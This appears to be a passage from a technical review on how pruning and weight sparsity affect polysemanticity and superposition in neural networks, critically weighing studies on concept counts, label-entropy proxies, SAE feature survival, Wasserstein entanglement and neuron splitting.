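| Network | Accuracy | Codes in the layer | Codes per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 77.1% | 105.5 | 3.3 |
| Random weights removed before training | 73.6% | 97.8 | 3.1 |
| Least important weights removed, the rest reset to their starting values and retrained | 76.7% | 106.9 | 3.3 |
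| Least important weights removed, no retraining | 76.1% | 112.1 | 3.5 |
| Least important weights removed, the rest trained further | 79.0% | 118.6 | 3.7 |

A neuron with codes for three groups responds to three different features, so codes per neuron is a reasonable measure of polysemanticity in this setting. It barely differs between the dense network and the one that was reset and retrained. The network that was pruned and trained further has the highest value, 3.7. Its total differs from the dense network's by 13 codes, but this could easily be chance because the totals have standard errors of five to seven codes. The dense network also didn't get the same further training.

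An increase in codes wouldn't necessarily mean that neurons respond to more groups. Bebchuk and Shavit count only weight patterns that match a code clearly enough. If a neuron already responded to a group in a less regular way, pruning could make its weights regular enough to count as a code.

As in ResNet-50, the total doesn't show how much the codes on individual neurons changed. In the network that was reset and retrained, only about 53% of the dense network's codes reappeared on the same neuron. Bebchuk and Shavit also found that early candidates for codes were more likely to disappear from neurons that had many other candidates. In one of their examples, a fourth code would have overloaded a neuron, and training moved that code to a neuron with fewer codes. Pruning could therefore make some neurons more polysemantic and others less while the average stays the same.

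Bebchuk and Shavit expect larger networks to rebuild their features from the new starting point that pruning gives them, but they don't claim that the same codes would appear. Their averages are the closest available measure to a count of features per neuron after pruning, and these averages show no large change at 50% sparsity.

### Studies with other yardsticks

von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, used an automatic score to compare versions of the image classifier GoogLeNet. They removed single weights, whole channels, or the connections from some of a layer's input channels. Their yardstick, the Mechanistic Interpretability Score, doesn't use concept labels. It takes example images that activate a neuron very strongly or very weakly, and measures how well visual similarity to these examples predicts the neuron's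 response to other images.

The score had a correlation of only 0.092 with the share of the network removed, so pruning explained less than 1% of its variation. Pruning might therefore leave neurons equally interpretable, but some networks with high scores had an accuracy of only 0.1%, which is what guessing would achieve with 1,000 classes. High scores and poor accuracy are compatible, as Von Rad and Seuffert note. A network that mainly distinguishes colours could be useless as a classifier even if each of its neurons responded predictably to one colour.

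Scores were consistently low in GoogLeNet's final layer, although each neuron there represents one class and would be expected to score high. In three pruned networks, the score was also almost unrelated to how accurately the network recognised the neuron's class, with correlations below 0.09. Perhaps images of one class often look too different from each other for the score to work well. In any case, if neurons with a single known function can get low scores, a stable average score is weak evidence that the number of concepts per neuron stayed the same.

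Von Rad and Seuffert trained an unpruned network for 50 more epochs to check whether extra training explained the high accuracy of their pruned networks. Their comparison of interpretability scores includes the original unpruned network but not this control.

Human alignment is one of the yardsticks in a study by Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*. They pruned two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, repeatedly removing the 20% of weights with the smallest magnitudes and retraining. For human alignment, they measured accuracy on 17 datasets of altered images, such as silhouettes and pictures with false colours, which people still recognise easily. They also compared attribution maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a decision, with outlines that people had drawn around the objects. One of their scores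 is

relevance mass accuracy = (relevance inside the outline) / (relevance in the whole image)

If 60% of a map's relevance falls on the fish in a picture, the score is 0.6.

Cassano and colleagues report "sweet spots", levels of pruning at which accuracy and the attribution scores both improve. ResNet-18 had one at 15% sparsity and ResNet-50 at 25.8%. The Swin transformer had only a partial one at 50%, because one of its scores got worse, and ViT-B-32 had none. The transformer results fit Zhang's finding that pruning didn't consistently improve attribution maps in DeiT-III, another vision transformer.

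Some of the sweet spots may be due to chance. With many pruning levels and several scores, a pruned network will probably beat the dense one on some score at some level even if pruning has no benefit. ResNet-18's sweet spots on silhouettes came after pruning steps 1, 8, 10, 12 and 14, which looks more like random variation than an ideal amount of pruning. Repeated training runs would help settle this.

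Although people drew the outlines, neither test measures polysemanticity. An attribution map could highlight only the car in an image even if every neuron contributing to the map also responded to pizzas or violins. A network might also recognise silhouettes better by combining its neurons differently, without any change in what they respond to.

The study that comes closest to looking at concepts is by Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*. They trained ResNet-18 on ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes, and pruned up to 70% of its weights with the lottery ticket procedure. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 86%. To find concepts, they used an automatic method called CRAFT, which cuts up images that the network assigns to a class and looks for patterns in the resulting activations. It approximates a table of activations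 A as

A ≈ UW

where no number in U or W is negative. Each row of W is a pattern across all the neurons in a layer, and U contains the strength of each pattern in each piece of an image. Suwal and colleagues extracted ten patterns and judged by eye what they represented in the class "parachute".

In the unpruned network, the most important pattern corresponded to brightly coloured parachutes against a blue sky. The main patterns were similar with 10% or 20% of the weights removed. From 30% onwards, they became more mixed, with parachutes appearing alongside water, unrelated fabric or abstract textures. At 70%, most patterns other than the top one were mixed or irrelevant.

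This seems to contradict Frankle and Bau, because the concepts became less coherent long before accuracy fell. In fact, accuracy was highest at 30% sparsity. But Suwal and colleagues examined only one class, used no concept labels, and judged coherence themselves. Fixing the number of patterns at ten may also have affected the result, because if a pruned network represented 12 distinct things in its parachute images, some of them would have to share a pattern.

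The two results can also both be true, because a CRAFT pattern can combine several neurons. For example, if one neuron responds only to parachutes and another only to water, but both are often active in the same image pieces, CRAFT could combine them into a single mixed pattern. Network Dissection would still find two separate detectors.

Suwal and colleagues' results on attribution maps show why one kind of interpretability can't replace another. They removed the pixels that a map ranked as most important and measured how much accuracy fell. For one of their two types of map, pruning improved the results most at 50% to 70% sparsity, the same range in which the concepts looked most mixed.

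### Does a proxy keep its meaning after pruning?

Even if researchers showed that label entropy tracks the number of concepts in a dense network, they couldn't assume the same relationship after pruning. Suppose that entropy rises by 0.2 nats for each concept a neuron responds to, but starts from a higher level in the pruned network:

dense: H = 2.8 + 0.2k

pruned: H = 3.0 + 0.2k

Here, k is the number of concepts, and the other numbers are invented. A neuron with two concepts in both networks has an entropy of 3.2 nats before pruning and 3.4 afterwards. Someone using only the dense formula would wrongly conclude that it had gained a third concept.

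The same shift could hide a real change. If a neuron has three concepts in the dense network and two in the pruned one, its entropy is 3.4 nats in both.

Checking the proxy within each network wouldn't reveal the problem, because in this example entropy correlates perfectly with the number of concepts among the dense neurons and among the pruned ones. Researchers would have to compare neurons with the same number of concepts across the two networks to discover the shift. Psychologists have a similar problem when they compare test scores between groups of people, and they call the property they need measurement invariance.

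If the slope β is the same in both networks, then

change in entropy = change in starting level + β × change in k

Comparing average entropies gives only the left side of the equation. For instance, label entropy in Zhang's networks was 0.40 nats higher at 90% sparsity than in the finetuned control. With a slope of 0.2 nats per concept, this difference could mean two more concepts per neuron if the starting level was the same in both networks, one more if it was 0.20 nats higher in the pruned network, or no more if it was 0.40 nats higher.

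The slope might change too. If the formula for the pruned network were H = 3.0 + 0.1k, a neuron with two concepts would have an entropy of 3.2 nats in both networks, so the proxy would seem to work. But if pruning increased the number of concepts from two to four, entropy would rise only to 3.4, which would look like a gain of one concept.

There are good reasons to expect such shifts. Higher background activation raises label entropy without adding a concept, and a neuron that misses more images of its class after pruning has lower discriminability even if it still responds to only one concept. Finetuning could have the same effects, so the dense network and the finetuned control might also need different formulas.

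The polysemanticity score of Dreyer and colleagues is probably less vulnerable to this than some other proxies. It uses only the images that activate a neuron most, and adding a constant to every activation doesn't change which images those are. However, they compared the score with people's judgements in ordinary trained networks. Pruning might leave fewer of a neuron's concepts among its top images, and the score would then miss some of them.

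### A test on the same neurons

To test whether a proxy stays valid, one would calculate it and count concepts for the same neurons, such as neuron 512 of a given layer, in the dense network, the finetuned dense control and the pruned network. The neurons should be a random sample, not the most important ones in each network.

The images would need labels for concepts that several classes share, such as wheels or stripes, and Broden has such labels. DeiT-III's 196 patches form a 14-by-14 grid, so one could compare the patches where a neuron is most active with the labelled areas, much as Network Dissection does for a convolutional network. At each of several cut-offs, the count should include every concept that passes, not only the best match. People who don't know which network a neuron comes from could then examine the images for some of the neurons, including images that activate them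 more weakly, to find concepts missing from the labels.

One would calculate label entropy on separate images and fit a line for each network:

H = α + βk

If the three lines coincide, one can read a difference in entropy as a difference in the number of concepts. If they are parallel but at different heights, one can correct for the gap. If their slopes differ, each network needs its own formula. The same analysis would work for discriminability and class variance, although their relationship to the number of concepts may not be a straight line.

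The lines would have to be fairly precise. With a slope of 0.2, an error of 0.1 nats in the gap between them corresponds to half a concept per neuron. If entropy has a standard deviation of about 0.5 nats among neurons with the same number of concepts, and the neurons vary independently, 200 neurons in each network would give the gap a standard error of about 0.05 nats. Measuring the same neurons in both networks could make the estimate more precise, but one would still need several finetuning and pruning runs to see how much the lines move by chance.

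Errors in the concept count could also make the lines look different when they aren't. Suppose the true slope is 0.2 in every network, but half of the variation in the measured counts for the pruned network is random error. The fitted slope for that network would be only about 0.1. If its neurons have two concepts on average, the starting level would also appear about 0.2 nats too high. Counting concepts twice, on separate sets of images, would show how large these errors are.

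A literature search found no study that does all of this, though one may exist. Zhang calculated the proxies and included the finetuned control, but didn't use concept labels. Frankle and Bau followed the same neurons and used concept labels, but they recorded only the best match for each neuron and didn't calculate any of Zhang's proxies.

*Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods* (2023) uses photographs of 200 bird species annotated with concepts. It trains classifiers to predict these concepts from the embeddings of networks at different stages of pruning. The results show which concepts a pruned network still carries information about, but not how many concepts each neuron responds to, because an embedding combines the values of many neurons.

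*Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) presents a method that learns to assign meanings to pruned neurons in language models. In one example, it links them to words such as "badly", which would help explain why the model became worse at recognising sentiment. The method describes what pruning affects, but it doesn't count the concepts each neuron responds to before and after pruning.

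An easier first test would use a small network with planted features that several classes share. Researchers could prune some copies, finetune others, and plot label entropy against the true number of features. If pruned and finetuned copies with the same number of features had different entropy even in this simple case, researchers would have a strong reason not to interpret differences in entropy between dense and pruned networks as differences in polysemanticity.

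## Do other measures of superposition change when weights are removed?

Superposition is a property of a whole layer, so you couldn't tell whether pruning changes it even from a perfect count of the concepts behind each neuron. Rotating a layer's features can make every neuron polysemantic without adding any features. Pruning individual weights leaves the number of neurons unchanged, so showing that it increases superposition requires evidence that the layer now represents more features or that their directions overlap more. Studies of pruned language models have instead examined the shape of neurons' outputs and whether SAE features survive. The most direct evidence comes from experiments on small networks with planted features, but those experiments added neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed.

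### How far a neuron's output is from a bell curve

In *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2024) record the weighted sum that a neuron computes, before any nonlinear function, over a large amount of text. These outputs roughly follow a normal distribution for most neurons in the three language models they studied, but are very irregular for a small group of neurons in every MLP block.

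To measure this, they rescale each neuron's outputs to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculate the Wasserstein distance to a standard normal distribution:

W = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(z) − Φ⁻¹(z)| dz

F⁻¹(z) is the value that a share z of the neuron's outputs fall below, and Φ⁻¹(z) is the corresponding value for the normal distribution. The distance is the average amount the outputs would have to move to match the normal distribution. In Llama-2-7B, the distance was 0.050 for a randomly chosen neuron and 0.524 for an irregular one.

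Sawmya and colleagues interpret a large Wasserstein distance as a sign of entanglement. They argue that when a layer packs many features into overlapping directions, inputs with different features become similar, and some neurons have to give very different outputs for similar inputs. They measure this with "mapping difficulty". For each pair of inputs, they divide the difference between the neuron's outputs by the difference between the inputs, after rescaling both, and then average over all pairs. In Pythia-1.4B, mapping difficulty correlates strongly with the Wasserstein distance.

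Some of this correlation follows from how the score is defined. All neurons in a layer receive the same inputs, so their scores can differ only because of their outputs. The rescaling divides output differences by their median, which makes the score depend on the shape of the output distribution. A few outputs far from the rest increase both the average difference relative to the median and the Wasserstein distance.

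The distance does help identify neurons that are sensitive to pruning. In Llama-3-8B, Sawmya and colleagues pruned only 3% of the neurons in each MLP layer, using SparseGPT, a method designed to keep the layer's outputs close to the originals. Pruning the neurons with the largest distances did far more damage than pruning random ones, and more than pruning those with the highest average output, the most variable output or the largest weights. Performance collapsed when they removed at least 95% of the weights of the high-distance neurons, but not when they did the same to random neurons.

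The comparison is somewhat uneven because SparseGPT removed more weights from the high-distance neurons, whose weights were slightly smaller on average. Sparing these neurons and pruning all the others more heavily didn't solve the problem.

### Does an irregular shape mean several concepts?

A neuron could be hard to prune because it does one precise job. The table shows the Wasserstein distance for idealised neurons that sum independent, equally weighted binary features.

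| Features the neuron adds up | How often each is present | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% of inputs | 0.85 |
| 1 | 50% of inputs | 0.54 |
| 4 | 50% of inputs | 0.26 |
| 100 | 50% of inputs | 0.05 |

A perfect detector for one rare concept has the largest distance, and a neuron that mixes 100 features has the smallest, about the same as the random neuron in Llama-2-7B. This follows from the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many small independent contributions tends towards a normal distribution. Real features are neither independent nor equally weighted, so an irregular neuron in a language model may well respond to several things. But the shape alone can't establish this, and in these examples the most irregular neuron responds to only one concept.

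Sawmya and colleagues also estimated how many normal distributions, from one to sixteen, best described each neuron's outputs. A neuron with more concepts might need more distributions. They compared the number of distributions with how much the neuron benefited from Sparse Expansion, which sorts a layer's inputs into groups and prunes a separate copy of the layer for each group. This number explained at most 0.1% of the variation in benefit. The Wasserstein distance was the best of the four predictors they tried.

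With Sparse Expansion, the average distance within groups fell for 98% of the most irregular neurons, by a median of 42%. Sawmya and colleagues describe this as disentangling the neurons. However, the distance would also fall for a neuron with only one concept. If a neuron gives high outputs for plural nouns and low outputs for singular ones, separating the two kinds of noun leaves one peak in each group.

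Pruning itself makes a neuron's outputs more normally distributed, perhaps because the errors from many missing weights add up to a nearly normal distribution and blur the original shape. A lower average distance from normal in a pruned network would then look like less entanglement, even though the neurons had only become less precise.

In one analysis, Sawmya and colleagues look beyond single neurons and estimate the number of features in a group of inputs by counting the perpendicular directions needed to account for 90% of the variance. In Pythia-1.4B at 80% sparsity, groups that needed more directions had a higher minimum error after pruning. This suggests that more varied inputs need more weights. However, this count can't detect superposition because it can't exceed the layer's number of dimensions, so three features in a plane would count as two at most.

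### Matching features before and after pruning

SAEs can represent more features than a layer has dimensions. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, used them to compare three small language models before and after pruning. They pruned Gemma 3 1B to sparsity levels between 20% and 60%, tested fewer levels for the other two models, and did not train any of the models further after pruning.

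They trained new SAEs on each version of a model and compared the directions of the SAEs' entries. A feature counts as surviving if an entry in the dense model's SAE and one in the pruned model's SAE are each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table also gives perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens a model would have to choose among to be as uncertain as it is about the next token.

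| Model and sparsity | Features surviving, Wanda | Features surviving, magnitude | Perplexity, dense | Perplexity, Wanda | Perplexity, magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, 30% | 66.9% | 52.1% | 64 | 822 | 333 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 30% | 79.4% | 21.3% | 410 | 489 | 2,359 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 50% | 71.1% | 51.1% | 18 | 53 | 2,583 |

Wanda preserved more features than magnitude pruning in all three models, and 3.7 times as many in Gemma 2. But magnitude pruning did much more damage to Gemma 2's predictions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the damage. In Gemma 3 at 30% sparsity, Wanda preserved more features but left the model with worse perplexity, so preserving more features doesn't necessarily mean the model works better.

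The random starting point of an SAE is a bigger problem. When Borobia and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same model from different starting points, only 1% to 4% of the features matched. They point out that far more, 50% to 80%, matched between dense and lightly pruned models, and conclude that the differences they measure come from pruning. However, the SAEs in these dense-to-pruned comparisons shared a seed, the number that determines the random starting point. If both SAEs began with identical directions, many features could match because they moved in similar ways during training or hardly moved. A fairer test would compare SAEs with different seeds across the dense and pruned models, or measure how well two SAEs with the same seed match when they are trained on different text.

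This could also affect the paper's most surprising result, that rare features survive better than frequent ones. Borobia and colleagues divided the dense model's features into five groups by how often they were active. In Gemma 3 at 30% magnitude sparsity, 76% of the rarest group survived, compared with 15% of the most frequent. Survival fell steadily from the rarest to the most frequent group in 11 of 17 conditions.

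They suggest that frequent features carry generic information in weights that many features share, while rare features depend on fewer, more specific weights. That may be true, but training could produce the same pattern. These SAEs keep only 64 entries active for each token, and rarely active entries get few updates. Those entries would stay closer to the starting values set by the shared seed and match more often, whatever the effect of pruning. This objection applies less to the gap between Wanda and magnitude pruning, because the shared seed would raise matches equally in both comparisons.

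### Are the surviving features more important?

Borobia and colleagues next tested whether the features that survive matter more for the model's output. They took the 100 features with the best matches and the 100 with the worst, set each one to zero in turn, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The effects of the two groups differed by at most 1.2% in every model. In the dense Gemma 3, the average effects were 0.695 and 0.696. They conclude that survival doesn't predict causal importance.

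The test may not have been able to detect a difference. As described, it replaces the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, minus one feature, and compares the result with the original output. But the full reconstruction already leaves 37% of the variance unexplained in the dense Gemma 3. This error would change the predictions whichever feature was removed, and could easily hide the effect of removing a single one. In all three models, the average effect also moved in the same direction as the SAE's error after pruning. Comparing against the output from the full reconstruction would isolate what each feature contributes.

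### Why an old SAE fits a pruned model worse

Researchers often want to keep using an SAE that they trained on the dense model. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* explains why this becomes less reliable. Pruning changes a layer's weights by ΔW, so an input x now produces an activation that differs by ΔW·x. The average squared size of this difference is the perturbation energy:

ε² = E[‖ΔW·x‖²]

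The paper proves an upper limit on the old SAE's error after pruning. The limit depends on the SAE's original error, the perturbation energy, and how sensitive the SAE is to small changes in its input.

This explains some of the difference between pruning methods. In the earlier example, removing the weight of 0.1 on the large input adds about 1 to the energy (1²), while removing the weight of 0.5 on the small input adds 0.25 (0.5²). Magnitude pruning would remove the 0.1 weight because it is smaller, even though this adds four times as much energy. Wanda avoids this mistake but, unlike SparseGPT, ignores correlations between inputs. If two inputs are always equal and have weights of 0.5 and −0.5, removing both changes nothing, yet Wanda would count each removal as a loss.

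The paper tested existing SAEs on Gemma 2 2B after removing half its weights, without retraining. The table gives each score as a percentage of its value in the dense model, averaged over layers.

| Score | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance the SAE explains | 90% | 98% | 96% |
| Predictions preserved when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations | 98% | 100% | 100% |
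| Removing an unwanted clue, such as gender, by switching off SAE entries | 64% | 88% | 81% |
| Harming one class and no others by switching off SAE entries | 29% | 73% | 72% |

After magnitude pruning, the SAE still reconstructs activations well enough to preserve most predictions, but interventions on its entries are much less effective. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the entries have kept their roles. Borobia and colleagues recommend reusing existing SAEs on models pruned with Wanda, partly because one left only 2.4% of the variance unexplained in Gemma 3 at 50% sparsity. But at that sparsity, the model's perplexity had risen from 64 to about 34,000.

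The theory does not fully explain the results. SparseGPT approximates the perturbation energy most closely, but Wanda did at least as well on all four scores. This is possible because the proof gives only an upper limit. The middle layers degraded most even though pruning added the least energy there. The paper suggests that these layers inherit errors from earlier ones.

### Why survival isn't the same as packing

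The share of features that survive pruning doesn't measure how tightly a layer packs them. Suppose two neurons represent three features. If pruning destroys one feature, only two-thirds survive, and the layer no longer has more features than dimensions. If all three survive and the layer gains a fourth, survival is 100%, but superposition has increased. An SAE trained before pruning can also fail when the packing stays the same, because rotating all the feature directions together would ruin its reconstructions without changing the number of features or how much they overlap.

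The experimental designs make it even harder to detect a change in the number of features. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* keeps the dense model's SAE, which has no entries for features that appear after pruning. Borobia and colleagues train new SAEs but fix their size and the number of active entries. In Gemma 3, all 9,216 entries were in use at every sparsity level, so the count could not increase.

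Both studies also apply SAEs to the residual stream rather than to MLP neurons, so their results can't show how many features each neuron carries. Comparing the effective number of features in an MLP block between dense and pruned networks, as Bereska and colleagues did for dropout, would address the question more directly, provided that the SAEs fit both networks equally well.

### Networks that train with few weights

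In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues impose sparsity while the network learns. They train small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The models start dense and reach their final sparsity about halfway through training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. Gao and colleagues also keep only a quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

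The finding that the smallest circuits in sparse models have about 16 times fewer connections than those in dense models comes from 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm learned which neurons and other components the model needs when the rest are fixed at their average activations. The sparse and dense models had similar loss on ordinary text prediction.

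The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and a later attention head copies this information to the end of the string. When Gao and colleagues checked the circuit's components on the full training data, only some were monosemantic. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over components that also did other things, though much less than in dense models. This evidence about neurons is encouraging, but it comes from inspecting selected circuits rather than counting concepts in a random sample.

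Activations also become sparser as weights do. Gao and colleagues measure this sparsity with kurtosis and treat a departure from the normal distribution as a good sign, whereas Sawmya and colleagues treat it as a sign of entanglement. The two groups measure different parts of the network, and two separate peaks would lower kurtosis while a few extreme values would raise it. Still, their opposite interpretations are another reason not to infer the number of concepts from a distribution's shape.

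*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the search can find circuits the full model doesn't use. Gao and colleagues showed that disabling a circuit badly harms performance on its task, but they acknowledge that their circuits don't meet a stricter test of faithfulness.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability. Barez and colleagues say it remains difficult to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

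### More neurons for the same number of weights

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) increase the number of neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. They split each neuron into two or more smaller ones and divide its inputs among them without overlap. Splitting adds output connections, so they remove the smallest weights to compensate, then train the network further. The dense network gets the same additional training.

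The planted features are groups of four inputs, and the network must output "yes" if all four inputs in any group are on. With eight groups and eight neurons, the dense network was 78.7% accurate. Splitting each neuron in two raised accuracy to 99.4% when the researchers kept each group's inputs together, and to 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random.

Random splitting helps because it separates most groups that used to share a neuron. If each neuron is split in two, each input has about a ½ chance of going to a particular half. Two groups still collide completely in that half only if all eight of their inputs go there, which has a probability of about (½)⁸. With twice as many neurons, the expected number of complete collisions falls to about 2 × (½)⁸ = 1/128 of its original value. But random splitting also breaks up many of the groups, which probably explains why it works less well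 than keeping them together.

Kong and colleagues measured superposition with the capacity shares Cᵢ introduced earlier. The sum of these shares rose after splitting, and the neurons' weight vectors became less similar in all but one setting. Larger improvements on both measures were associated with larger gains in accuracy. These results are better evidence about superposition than feature survival is, because the features are known and the measure accounts for their overlap.

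Even so, some of the improvement follows from the procedure itself. Total capacity can't exceed the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons doubles the limit. Splitting also makes weight vectors less similar before any further training. If each of two neurons keeps a random half of its inputs, they share only about a quarter of the original inputs, and their cosine similarity falls by about half. The gain in accuracy shows that the new arrangement is useful, but the two measures don't show that the network learned to separate features.

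The method also improved image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes of images, a split network that started with 32 neurons matched a dense network with 1.2 times as many nonzero weights. Kong and colleagues had no list of true features for the images, so those experiments show less about polysemanticity.

### Does sparsity have to shape training?

The contrast between Gao's models and pruned networks might suggest that sparsity makes neurons more interpretable only if it is present during training. A network trained with few connections could develop features that suit them, while a network that loses connections later is limited to the features it learned when dense.

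The evidence for this is weak. Kong and colleagues trained their dense networks almost to completion before splitting them, and still found less overlap between features. On CIFAR-100, splitting earlier gave the best final accuracy, but late splits also beat the dense network. Other results also count against the idea. Frankle and Bau's pruned networks relearned almost everything with the remaining weights, without gaining concept detectors. In Bebchuk and Shavit's experiment, removing half the weights before training left the number of codes per neuron nearly unchanged.

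Width could explain the contrast at least as well as timing does. Gao and colleagues found that a wider model with the same number of nonzero weights had a lower loss and smaller circuits. Kong and colleagues also added neurons without adding weights. Ordinary pruning only removes weights, so features gain no extra neurons to spread across.

Gao's sparsest models also lack far more of their weights (99.9%) than Zhang's pruned transformers (at most 90%). The circuit results are difficult to compare too. Zhang found circuits with about 2.5 times fewer connections at 70% sparsity, but removing 70% of the connections from a fixed set of neurons would alone leave about 3.3 times fewer.

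To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would need to train two networks with the same width, data and final number of weights. One would become sparse early in training, and the other would become sparse late and then train further until it reached a similar loss. Counting labelled or planted features on a random sample of neurons in both networks would show whether early sparsity makes neurons less polysemantic, which comparing circuit sizes can't show.
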